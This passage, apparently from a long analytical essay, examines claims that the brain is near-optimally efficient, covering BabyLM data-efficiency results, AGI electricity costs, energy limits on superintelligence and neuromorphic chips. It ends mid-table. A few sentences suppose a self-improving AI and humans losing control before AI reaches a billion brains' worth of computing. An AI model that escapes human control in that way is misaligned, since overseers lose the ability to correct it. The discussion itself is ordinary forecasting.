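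Some problems do seem to need long sequences of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of steps that grows very slowly with the problem's size, roughly as a power of the logarithm. Other problems are inherently serial. Mathematicians widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems ordinary computers solve quickly are inherently serial. One example of a serial problem is Rule 110, in which eight simple rules determine each row of black and white cells from the row above. Nobody knows a general way to find a distant row without working out the ones in between. A shallow network can replace a deep one on some problems, but it may need exponentially more width.

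A language model with a fixed number of layers faces the same limit on each pass. Liu and colleagues explain that it can get past the limit through chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. People do something similar, but slowly, when they think for an hour or use paper. At 10 milliseconds per step, a person would take about 116 days to do a calculation with a billion sequential steps, while a gigahertz processor would need about a second.

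These results concern the hardest cases of each problem. Particular cases may have shortcuts, and a rough answer is often good enough. Recognising a face evidently doesn't need a long chain of steps, so the brain's circuits may well be close to the minimum depth for tasks of that kind. Cannell's evidence does not cover tasks such as exact simulation or long arithmetic, where the speed of sequential steps matters most. He accepts that the brain is poor at multiplying large numbers.

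### Learning from words

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children hear about 50 million words by age five, when they handle grammar much as adults do. Large language models in 2026 typically learn from trillions of words.

| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child by the age of five | 50 million |
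| Person by 64, at the same rate | 640 million |
| Person by 64, by Cannell's count | 10 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020), by Cannell's count | 100 billion |
| Large models in 2026 | Trillions |

Cannell's figure for a person assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Including words read would raise the estimate of 640 million, but hardly by the factor of sixteen needed to match Cannell's figure. His figure makes more sense as a count of moments of experience, an interpretation he also offers. A model that has read a trillion words has had 20,000 times as many as a five-year-old, close to the gap of three or four orders of magnitude given in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023).

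The comparison changes if it includes all sensory input. At Cannell's 10 bits per word, even 10 trillion words contain only 10¹⁴ bits, a tenth of his estimate of the sensory input in a human lifetime. But much of that input is repetitive, and little of it teaches grammar or history.

The brain clearly learns language from far less text than present models do, but this doesn't show that it is a near-optimal learner. Cannell tries to show that with theory. An ideal learner considers many explanations at once and discards about half of them with each bit of evidence. From this he derives a power law, in which cutting error by a given proportion always multiplies the computing needed by the same factor. Deep learning follows such laws, so he places it and the brain in the same optimal class. That class is too broad to settle the question, because it includes both children and language models,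 which differ about 10,000-fold in the text they need.

### Training on child-sized amounts of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from as many words as a child hears. Teams train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

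The most common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model succeeds when it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5, and individual people score about 0.9. In the review by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 0.81 after 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Models therefore learn most of the common grammar from very little text, and ten times as much text improves the score only a little.

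Rarer constructions are harder for models to learn. GPT-2, an older design, scored only 0.65 on a test of these after training on 10 million words. With any amount of text below 100 million words, it hardly beat chance at forming questions. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams could show their models the same 100 million words up to ten times, which is help that children don't get. Even so, the models had too little data to learn new tasks reliably from a few examples in a prompt. In earlier research, the circuits behind that skill appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

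The competition also tests the remedies Cannell proposed in 2022, which were to choose informative material, arrange it as a curriculum and link words to visual input. Many teams have tried putting simple sentences first, but Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Ordering the material by the model's own progress helped more, though people may not learn that way. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on images and text generally did worse than models trained on text alone, perhaps because of how the competition was set up. The most effective entries changed the network's design or its training objective.

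Training on real speech to children made little difference either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on common grammar as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from about as much text as a person encounters, but not yet in the way people do. So far, making training more like a child's experience has improved these models less than changing the models themselves.

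### Vision and Go

Cannell thought in 2022 that deep learning had arguably matched the brain's data efficiency in vision and Go, but not in language. His evidence on vision comes from ImageNet, a test with about a million labelled photographs. Trained people included the right label in their first five guesses about 95% of the time, and the best networks of 2021 did so 99% of the time. One network matched the trained people using a tenth of the labels, or about 100 per category.

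People's general experience makes it hard to compare their learning with that of neural networks trained on ImageNet. By Cannell's estimate, a person of 32 has seen about a billion images, a thousand times as many as ImageNet contains. But that experience also teaches people to judge distance, catch balls and read faces, none of which ImageNet tests. Many of the networks also have a built-in advantage called weight sharing, which means they apply the same filter to every part of an image, so what they learn from one part applies to the rest. Brains can't easily do this, because each synapse serves only one place. The evidence supports parity in naming the objects in photographs, which is only a small part of vision.

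The claim about Go rests on an arithmetic mistake. Cannell estimates that a professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from about 400,000. He says its successor, AlphaZero, reached champion level after 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which he gives as 4 million positions, or 40,000 games. The correct product is 400 million positions, or 4 million games. By his method, AlphaZero needed about 100 times as many games as a professional, although the number would be lower if training reused some positions.

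His better example is EfficientZero, which learned to play Atari video games at a human level from two hours of play. It made up for the short playing time by evaluating a huge number of imagined moves. Cannell concludes that the brain learns more from each imagined move than these programs do.

Language models have improved greatly since 2022 but still learn from far more data than people do. Cannell expected that models would need about 10¹⁴ weights to match people, as many as a brain has synapses. In 2025, Olin-Ammentorp reported that models already matched or exceeded people on some language tasks, and that the largest had somewhat more than 10¹² weights. At one byte per weight, that is about a terabyte, compared with 59 to 590 terabytes for the brain. The brain also has to run a body, but the difference suggests that a machine can be good at language with much less memory than a brain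 if it trains on much more text. Developers could use this approach because text was plentiful, but as new text becomes scarce, they may have to build models that learn more from less.

### The energy of an upbringing

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life uses as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. He counts the whole body, at about 100 watts, because a learner uses the body to gather information. The total is about 22 megawatt-hours, of which the brain uses about 4.4.

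Training larger models takes far more energy, reaching billions of watt-hours. One billion watt-hours would cover about 46 human upbringings. Olin-Ammentorp attributes much of the difference to how each system learns. An experience changes only the parts of the brain involved in it, and a person can use the new knowledge at once. Standard training adjusts all of a model's weights over all of its data, and usually ends before anyone uses the model.

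But a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, whereas every person needs a new upbringing. If a model that took a billion watt-hours to train answers 100 billion questions, training adds 0.01 watt-hours to each, which is small compared with the 0.34 watt-hours a short answer uses. For a person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the 22 megawatt-hours used in their upbringing come to about 270 watt-hours per hour of work, more than ten times what the brain uses in that hour. The brain learns on much less energy than a large model, but a widely used model can need less training energy per task.

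### Should evolution count as training?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a new model usually starts from random weights. If evolution counts as training, the human side of the comparison needs vastly more data and energy. Olin-Ammentorp lists evolution as the slowest of the ways humans learn, but his 25-year figure covers only about one generation.

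Linguists have long disagreed about how much evolution passes on. Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on grammar, because the sentences they hear are consistent with infinitely many grammars. Some researchers say that language models have refuted him. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models still need more text than any human encounters to do consistently well. But they add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right.

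Evolution cannot supply most of what an adult knows. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is about 1/80,000 of even the lower estimate of the brain's storage. That is enough for rules of learning, a rough wiring plan and some instincts. The forum post *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* draws on an analogy between the genome and a program's source code. On this view, a training run corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and evolution corresponds to the research that produced the learning algorithm. A comparison that counts evolution as part of human learning should therefore also count the decades of research and failed experiments behind the machine.

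Cannell's claim is about how well a finished design learns, so it is better to leave evolution out when judging it. But evolution matters to anyone who hopes to copy that design. If children need so few words because of structure they inherit, developers will have to find that structure, or something that works as well, before their models can learn from as few words as a child does.

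## If the brain is near-optimal, must AGI be built like it?

Even if no conventional machine of the brain's size and power use could do much better than the brain, AGI might still look quite different. The brain's efficiency would imply a brain-like AGI only if engineers worked under much the same constraints as evolution did. Those constraints would also have to allow only a few good designs, which is not guaranteed, because many different designs can lie on the same Pareto frontier. And competition would have to be strong enough to drive out designs that waste energy.

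### Constraints on brains and data centres

Efficiency is output per unit of something, and a design that is best per joule may be poor per dollar or per hour. Vaniver, a commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, was willing to grant that brains are efficient by one measure, but suggested that AI's main value may come from switching to another measure. Human brains evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, but a computer owner can run 200 watts through a GPU and let the heat escape into the room for almost nothing.

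The brain also evolved under pressures to stay small that don't apply to a data centre. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay on forecasting AI, notes that a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder. A longer education would be dangerous too, because an animal with a childhood ten times as long has far more time to get eaten. These pressures would have favoured instincts and clever, compact circuits, even if a bigger and simpler brain with more training would have worked just as well.

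A brain also has to grow from a single cell, using materials from food, and then work for decades without replacement parts. These requirements rule out many materials. One commenter on Cannell's essay noted that copper conducts about 100 million times better than salt water, which is roughly what fills an axon, but is toxic to cells.

A company can buy more power, pump in cold water and replace a chip that fails. It can also easily add a second GPU. People can't add a second brain to their bodies, though they get round this by forming organisations, as Vaniver acknowledged. Companies do run short of money, chips and time.

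Brains and computers both have to get rid of heat, and both need time and energy to move data. A robot that carries its own computer and battery faces much the same constraints as an animal, and Cannell considers energy efficiency extremely important for such robots. The case for brain-like hardware is therefore stronger for robots than for data centres.

### Birds and aeroplanes

People who doubt the inference often compare brains with birds. A bird flies a long way on few calories, but petroleum is a cheap source of energy, so an aeroplane can burn much more and still cost less to run. An aeroplane also gets from New York to London much faster. Vaniver added that anyone who had expected engineers to match birds' efficiency first would have wrongly predicted slow progress in aviation.

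AI Impacts has reversed its finding on whether animals or machines fly more efficiently. The original version of *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* found that the most efficient flying animal beat the most efficient machine. It estimated that a joule could move 1.4 to 3.0 kilograms of albatross one metre, but only 0.39 to 0.83 kilograms of Boeing 747. In the revised comparison (AI Impacts, 2020), the Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft, is about a hundred times as efficient as the albatross.

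Animals are again more efficient than machines if we ignore weight and count only distance per unit of energy. A monarch butterfly can travel 100 to 600 kilometres on a kilojoule, while the Zephyr S can travel about 1.5. So which flyer is most efficient depends on the measure and on which machines people have built so far. None of these measures includes speed or cost per passenger, which matter more to an airline.

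Kokotajlo makes a broader argument from the history of flight. His research assistant collected the power-to-weight ratios of engines from before and after the first aeroplanes. Powered flight arrived at about the time that engines' power-to-weight ratio matched that of bird muscle, although people still did not understand how birds soared or steered. Kokotajlo thinks the Wright brothers were first partly because they studied birds and experimented a great deal, but that engines determined the decade when someone would succeed.

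He then asks the reader to imagine that AGI needs only a simple neural network, ten times larger than a human brain and trained for ten times as long. He thinks the human brain would look the same in that world, because evolution makes things complex and efficient even when something simple and wasteful would do. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. So if a complex, efficient brain is about equally likely whether AGI is easy or hard to build, its complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence either way.

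Kokotajlo thinks that pointing to a feature of the brain makes a good argument only if it shows that AGI needs the feature and that engineers won't soon work out how to provide it. He thinks learning from little data might pass this test. An AI that manages a company or leads an army can't practise on millions of examples, and if it learns too slowly, the world will have changed before it becomes competent. He called this a good argument but was not yet persuaded, because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed birds' energy efficiency.

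All of this is about how hard AGI is to build, whereas Cannell's claim is about its form. Cannell said he generally agreed with the essay, and he thinks the brain's efficiency is a reason to expect AGI soon, because it implies that the brain does no more computing than GPUs can. Kokotajlo later accepted that his essay did not contradict Cannell's. But Kokotajlo's test also applies to form. If AGI doesn't need the brain's energy efficiency, that efficiency gives designers no reason to copy the brain.

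Kokotajlo calls the history of flight weak evidence because it is only one case, and he would like someone to study other machines that have a counterpart in nature. Flight also gives Cannell some support. Aeroplanes have wings, as birds do, because wings are a good way to get lift, but engineers left out feathers and flapping. By analogy, AGI might share the features of the brain that physics makes hard to avoid and few of the others.

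### How many good designs are there?

Cannell's best reason for expecting few good designs is that keeping memory apart from the processor is increasingly inefficient. Any very large network would benefit from computing where it stores data, whoever designs it. But Cannell sometimes uses "neuromorphic" for all hardware that does this, including chips that have little else in common with a brain. This broad definition makes his prediction more plausible but less specific.

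He also points out that large brains evolved separately in three groups of mammals. By his figures, the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, has about 20 billion neurons in humans, 6 billion in elephants and 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales, and all three animals can live more than 40 years. This is some evidence that long-lived, intelligent mammals benefit from large brains. But all three inherited neurons, synapses and a cortex from a common ancestor, so we can't learn from them how many designs would work with different parts.

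Algorithms are harder to judge. Several commenters suggested that brains and today's neural networks might both be very inefficient, and that there might be a much better method that neither evolution nor researchers have found. Byrnes thought the similar efficiency of brains and networks was weak evidence against such a method. Cannell disagreed, arguing that evolution had come close to the optimum on so many other measures that we should expect the same here, especially as deep learning was arriving at similar algorithms.

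One commenter imagined an algorithm that did everything the brain does, but better and with a millionth of the computing. Cannell replied that such an algorithm is probably impossible, and that anyone who thinks otherwise has the burden of proof. The commenter admitted having little evidence that it exists.

Others cited John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, two mathematicians who did extraordinary work with brains that presumably used no more energy than anyone else's. Cannell did not accept that von Neumann showed the brain could be orders of magnitude more productive. Still, people with similar hardware differ widely in ability, which suggests that a fixed amount of computing leaves room for better methods.

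### Capable but wasteful machines

Byrnes also thought Cannell had the order of events wrong. He understood Cannell to mean that engineers would first match the brain's efficiency, and that AI could then improve itself quickly only if chips could still get better. Byrnes expects researchers to find algorithms that match the brain's abilities in some respects but are far less efficient, because people are willing to run them on GPUs drawing hundreds of kilowatts. Fast improvement might then come from better code, more or better training, or more chips.

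Cannell replied that he, too, thinks the main obstacle is knowledge of algorithms. He estimated that early AGI on GPUs would use 1 kilowatt per agent, about 100 times what he thinks a brain uses and 10 times what a human body uses. He did not think the higher energy use would matter much at first, since by his estimate a worker costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they run on.

Cannell and his critics therefore agree that the first AGI could be much less efficient than a brain. So his claim that economic pressure makes AGI brain-like must apply later, when energy has become expensive enough to change what engineers build.

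### What an agent's electricity costs

An agent that runs all year uses electricity for 8,760 hours, so its yearly electricity cost is its power in kilowatts × 8,760 × the price per kilowatt-hour. *Terrestrial Data Center Energy Cost* puts the average price for AI data centres in 2026 at about 6.5 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4 to 6 cents in 2020–2023. The 2026 figure is rough, but doubling it would not change the conclusion.

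Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that a large data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems costs $8.5 million a year in total for each megawatt of computing equipment, or $8,500 per kilowatt. This includes chips, buildings and electricity. The table compares these costs with an illustrative salary of $100,000.

| Item | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity for a 20-watt agent | 11 to 16 |
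| Electricity for a 1-kilowatt agent | 570 to 790 |
| All data centre costs for a 1-kilowatt agent (Epoch AI) | 8,500 |
| Renting a GPU for one agent (Cannell's estimates in the comments) | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| A worker's salary | 100,000 |

Electricity is only about 7 to 9% of the total cost of the 1-kilowatt agent, or somewhat more with cooling. Cutting the agent's power use to 20 watts would save roughly $670 a year in electricity, but brain-like hardware would cancel that saving if it raised the agent's other costs by more than about 9%. The true saving would be larger, because a site that uses less power also needs less cooling and electrical equipment, but chips would still account for much of the cost.

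Power also looks like a small expense in another estimate. Energy Central's *What to know about how Big Tech spends on data centers*, summarising an Axios report, cites the consulting firm McKinsey's figure of 7.6% for power's share of data centres' capital spending. This figure agrees with electricity's share of running costs only by chance, because the two measure different things. The summary adds that grid limits could eventually raise prices enough to change the economics.

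Cannell's own estimate for power and cooling was higher, about $2,000 a year per agent. With GPU rental at $5,000 to $20,000, he concluded that early AGI would have little or no cost advantage over people in low-paid physical work and perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming or research. He expected even the tenfold advantage to shrink at first, because demand would make GPU prices rise sharply until factories could make more.

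Kokotajlo objected that $2,000 a year is negligible for an AGI, so energy could hardly be a tight constraint. He jokingly compared energy efficiency to "cheese efficiency", since a design that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would fail, but no one is planning one. Cannell replied that the comparison made no sense because computation is itself a way of organising energy.

The joke exaggerates, but the figures mostly support Kokotajlo in the case of the first AGI. At 2026 prices, an agent's electricity would cost $100,000 a year only if it drew about 150 kilowatts, more than 7,000 times as much as a brain. With the rest of the data centre included, the total is $8,500 per kilowatt per year, so an agent would reach $100,000 at about 12 kilowatts, or 600 times the brain's power. Both power limits could be several times higher, because an agent running continuously works more than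 four times as many hours as an employee.

### When power becomes scarce

Cannell agreed that energy would probably not be a tight economic constraint on early AGI. He expects energy's share of the cost to grow later, as chips become cheaper to make and slower progress in chip design keeps them useful for longer. More importantly, the number of agents could grow until the world's power supply limits it.

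Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency figures in a 2026 Our World in Data article. This implies an average world supply of around 3.7 terawatts. A billion agents at 1 kilowatt each would need 1 terawatt, more than a quarter of that supply. Eight billion, roughly one per person, would need more than twice the total. Cannell predicted in the essay that the world could support "billions" of such agents without a dramatic increase in power production, which looks optimistic for more than a billion agents.

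A billion agents at 20 watts each would need 20 gigawatts. AI data centres already had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI added up the rated power of the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers and multiplied by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. With the same multiplier, a 300-watt GPU of the kind Cannell had in mind would need about 750 watts in all, which suggests that his figure of 1 kilowatt per agent was reasonable.

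On his assumptions, 30 gigawatts would power 30 million agents. AI would have to grow more than thirtyfold before it needed the terawatt that a billion agents would use, so energy is still far from limiting AI worldwide. In *AI Electricity use*, John Q (2026) draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's 2025 accounts: AI now uses little electricity, and would still use little if demand grew at a high but plausible rate. It would need an enormous amount only if it grew enough to justify AI companies' current valuations.

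Local shortages can arise much sooner. Data centres use 5% of US electricity, and Our World in Data says the main difficulty is that they are concentrated on a few grids. The price increase since 2023 came largely from higher charges for reserving generating capacity in PJM, a grid region in the eastern United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Local grids may not be able to expand that quickly.

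A shortage of this kind makes efficiency worth far more than the money it saves on electricity. Suppose a company can get only 1 gigawatt at a site. It could run 1 million agents at 1 kilowatt each, or 50 million at 20 watts. If each agent brought in $10,000 a year after the cost of its chips, the more efficient design would bring in another $490 billion a year, while the site's annual electricity bill would be less than $1 billion. The example assumes cheap chips and enough work for the extra agents, but it shows how scarce power could create the pressure that Cannell expects even while electricity stays cheap.

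Cannell thinks brain-like hardware would win that competition. In his account, chip progress runs into a series of barriers, and fewer kinds of design get past each one. Conventional processors that work mainly in sequence have already stalled. GPUs will stall when the energy used by each operation stops falling, and machines that compute inside their memory will go further. After that, only reversible and quantum computers could improve. Kokotajlo said that if the original essay had included this explanation, he would not have objected to the claim that AGI will become more like the brain.

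Cannell illustrates the advantage with two machines of equal price. One runs 1,000 copies of a single mind at human speed, and the other runs 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed. Nobody would buy the first, but the example assumes that engineers can build the second for the same price, which they have not done. A company short of power could get more work per watt from brain-like hardware, but also from smaller models or better GPUs. It could also build somewhere with more electricity.

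The pressure to save energy also applies mainly to hardware and to how much computing an algorithm needs. A company that wants more work from each watt has no particular reason to give its AI a human upbringing, unless this turns out to be an efficient way to train it.

### Effects on the speed of AI progress

Cannell expects slower progress after AGI because he thinks there is little left to gain from better chips. He estimates that GPUs could eventually hold about 100 times as many transistors in the same area as in 2021, but that the energy used by each operation will fall less than tenfold. Designers would therefore have to leave many transistors switched off or find extreme ways of cooling them. An AI that was brilliant at designing ordinary chips would soon run out of improvements.

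Byrnes did not think this would prevent a fast takeoff, by which he meant a leap in ability within days, weeks or at most months. Making better chips takes too long to contribute much in that time, even if large improvements are possible. Better code, better training and using more chips could all raise ability faster, and a limit on energy per operation does not prevent any of them. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in one year, mostly for reasons other than better hardware, which shows how much room for improvement software can have.

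A limit on efficiency would still affect how far computing could grow. Cannell estimated that the GPUs Nvidia made in 2021 could perform as many operations per second as about 5 million brains, though he later stressed that they had far too little memory to run that many. He expected the total computing power of GPUs to exceed that of all human brains in about a decade, perhaps through a 30-fold rise in Nvidia's revenue and a 30-fold improvement in computing per dollar. As chips approach their limits, more of the growth has to come from spending on new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

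One participant in the discussion inferred that an AI improving itself would stall at the equivalent of roughly a billion human brains until it could increase the world's energy supply. Its demand for power might also alert regulators before then. Kokotajlo thought this limit wouldn't matter, because humans would have lost control long before AI used a billion brains' worth of computing. He also objected to measuring intelligence by energy, because SpaceX employees use about as many calories as the same number of high-school students but accomplish far more. Cannell attributed most of that difference to knowledge and training.

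Even today's power supply allows for many agents. Running around the clock, 30 million of them would work as many hours as about 130 million full-time employees. If Cannell is right about the power each agent needs, energy would limit AI only after AI had become a large part of the workforce. A near-optimal brain would then be a reason to expect slower growth at a late stage, but much less reason to expect a slower rise to human level or slower first advances beyond it.

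### Is there a hard energy limit on superintelligence?

Some researchers believe energy will stop AI much earlier. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that present chips use so much energy that an artificial superintelligence, a system significantly more intelligent than humans, is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. They estimate its power with what they call the Erasi equation:

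*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E*(brain) is the power of a human brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts, and *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same work. *G* is the number of people the system has to outperform together. The last factor, *s*, is the margin by which it has to outperform them, which the paper sets at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

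Their main estimate uses *f* = 2.7 × 10¹³ and all 8 billion people, which gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. Using one person gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The value of *f* comes from the Swiss Blue Brain Project, which simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Its supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of their activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 100 billion neurons, which gives 2.7 gigawatts, and compare this with the brain's 12 watts. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation runs about that many times slower than real brain tissue.

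The paper gives the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10⁸, but it is about 2.3 × 10⁸. Correcting this lowers the paper's estimates by a factor of four, but they are still so large that the argument barely changes.

A more serious problem is that the simulation measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's biology, which AGI may not need to do. Cannell made the same distinction in the discussion of his essay, saying that closely emulating a brain could take arbitrarily more computing than the brain itself does. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they argue that it must do the same amount of computation, just as moving a cart takes the same work whether a car or an ox pulls it. That comparison fails because two programs can reach the same answer with very different numbers of operations.

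They accept that a less detailed model might use a thousand times less energy, but say this would not be enough. They also discount AI's success at tasks such as writing, because their standard for intelligence is matching the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the brain's chemistry to meet it.

Using Cannell's estimate for *f* changes the result substantially. An agent that draws 1 kilowatt uses about 83 times the power of a 12-watt brain.

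| Computer's energy use relative to a brain (*f*) | People to outperform (*G*) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts |
| 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts |
| 83 | 8 billion | 2.4 × 10¹³ watts |
| 83 | 1 | 3 kilowatts |

Even with the lower *f*, a machine that had to outdo all of humanity would need over six times the world's electricity. But a system could be far more intelligent than any person without replacing the combined activity of all human brains, much of which goes into tasks like walking and seeing. Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that a group's intellectual output does not grow in proportion to its size.

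The value of *G* also changed between versions of the paper. The preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, used 8 million people, assuming that 1% of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating. The published version uses a number a thousand times larger. It also calls energy "a significant if not insurmountable barrier", whereas the preprint claimed a hard limit.

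Stiefel and Coggan reach a stronger version of Cannell's conclusion. They speculate that only a machine that closely follows biological strategies could compete with biological intelligence, and suggest that engineers might build one from large organic molecules. Cannell expects GPUs to reach AGI first and brain-like chips to replace them later. They disagree mostly because they estimate *f* differently. Cannell thinks a GPU needs about 100 times a brain's energy to do the same work, while Stiefel and Coggan think computers need trillions of times as much.

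## Does building chips like brains save energy?

Engineers already build neuromorphic chips, so we can partly test Cannell's prediction that brain-like hardware will outcompete other designs once power becomes scarce. These chips use much less energy than GPUs when they serve a single user or have to answer very quickly, but most of that saving disappears when a GPU can serve hundreds of users at once.

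### What the chips borrow from brains

Many neuromorphic chips send signals as spikes, so each part works only when something has changed. To run a layer of an artificial neural network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary chip does a million multiplications. If only 20 inputs spike, a neuromorphic chip uses just the 20,000 weights attached to them. A spike either happens or doesn't, so the chip can add up those weights without multiplying. The processors can sleep until spikes arrive, as the researcher Oliver Rhodes explained in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026).

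Putting a chip's processors to sleep saves less energy than one might expect. According to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026), the chip, which has 152 small processors, draws 0.42 watts at its lower voltage when all of them are busy and 0.24 watts when all of them are asleep. Neurons also save less energy than one might expect when they are silent.

Neuromorphic chips also keep weights beside the circuits that use them, as synapses do, which saves the energy of fetching them from separate memory. Some designs represent numbers as analogue quantities, such as voltages and currents, instead of bits. A single tiny device can then replace a digital multiplier if low precision is enough.

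### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar combines memory and analogue arithmetic in a grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. A memristor is a resistor whose resistance an applied voltage can change, and which keeps its new resistance when the power is off. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) explains how the grid calculates a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its row's voltage multiplied by its conductance, so the conductance acts as a weight. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents flowing into each column add up.

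Here is a small example, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA).

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS, giving 2 µA | 40 µS, giving 8 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 µS, giving 3 µA | 20 µS, giving 2 µA |
| Total current | 5 µA | 10 µA |

The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once. Conductance can't be negative, so a weight that can be positive or negative needs two memristors. If the circuit subtracts column B from column A, the pair acts as one column with weights of −30 and +10, and the result is −5 µA.

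The memristors in this example draw 2.5 microwatts in total. If the circuit takes 10 nanoseconds to settle, they use 25 femtojoules, or about 6 per multiplication. Nvidia's B300 uses about 200 femtojoules per multiplication at its rated peak, so the crossbar looks about thirty times more efficient.

But the rest of the computer is usually digital, so a converter has to turn each column's current into bits. Suppose it uses 1,000 femtojoules per reading. In a column of two memristors, that adds 500 femtojoules to each multiplication and wipes out the advantage, while in a column of 250 it adds only 4. Designers therefore want large grids, but current can leak from a row to the wrong column through a chain of several memristors. Markovic and colleagues put the maximum size of a plain grid at a few hundred rows by a few hundred columns. Adding a transistor at every crossing helps, but makes the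 grid physically bigger and more complicated.

### Language models on Loihi 2 and NorthPole

Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's NorthPole are digital. They keep weights near their processors but do ordinary arithmetic with them.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. Nearly every weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scaling factor, which lets the chip add instead of multiplying. They put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate chip. The system generated 41.5 tokens a second at 0.41 joules each. A conventional model of similar size, running on a small Nvidia GPU, the Jetson Orin Nano, generated 13 to 15 tokens a second at 0.72 to 1.2 joules each.

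Loihi 2's advantage over the much larger H100 was even greater. The same 370-million-weight model used about 10 joules per token on the H100, because a small model serving one user leaves most of that chip idle. But the H100 used less energy than Loihi 2 to read long prompts, because a GPU can process many prompt tokens at once. With a 16,000-token prompt, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token and Loihi 2 used 3.7.

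Converting the weights and signals to Loihi 2's number formats did not reduce accuracy in tests on a GPU, but choosing a model that suits the chip did. The model averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 41.1% for a conventional model of the same size. A Qwen model with 500 million weights scored 51.1% and used 0.79 to 1.2 joules per token on the Jetson. Abreu and colleagues think better training could close much of that gap. For now, replacing Qwen with the Loihi 2 system would roughly halve the energy per token but mean using a noticeably worse model.

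These results are preliminary, and the layers that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers did not run on the chips. Abreu and colleagues had estimated from a single chip that the whole model would need 0.059 joules per token. The 24-chip system used seven times as much, partly because signals had to travel between chips. The language model ran on a 32-chip machine. Intel's largest Loihi 2 machine, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips and room for 128 billion synapses, about 1/800 of the low estimate for a brain.

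Each NorthPole chip spreads its memory among 256 cores but doesn't use spikes. Appuswamy, DeBole and colleagues (2024) ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. They reported 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a GPU running at its lowest latency (the shortest wait for each token). A GPU reaches its lowest latency with small batches, which waste the most energy. Compared with GPUs running efficiently, NorthPole had 46.9 times lower latency, according to the blog post *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (dmodha, 2024), which doesn't claim a similar saving in energy.

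DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran a larger model, with 8 billion weights, across 84 cards. The system served 28 users at once, gave each a token every 2.8 milliseconds, and drew 10 kilowatts including the servers, or about 1 joule per token. To fit the model on the cards, they cut its weights to 4 bits, then retrained it for up to two weeks on eight H100s. The retrained model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original, so the lower precision did no measurable harm.

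The next table adds Chung and colleagues' measurement on Nvidia's B200. Its last column divides by model size, which is only a rough correction.

| Hardware | Weights | Users at once | Joules per token | Joules per token per billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 370 million | 1 | 10 | 27 |
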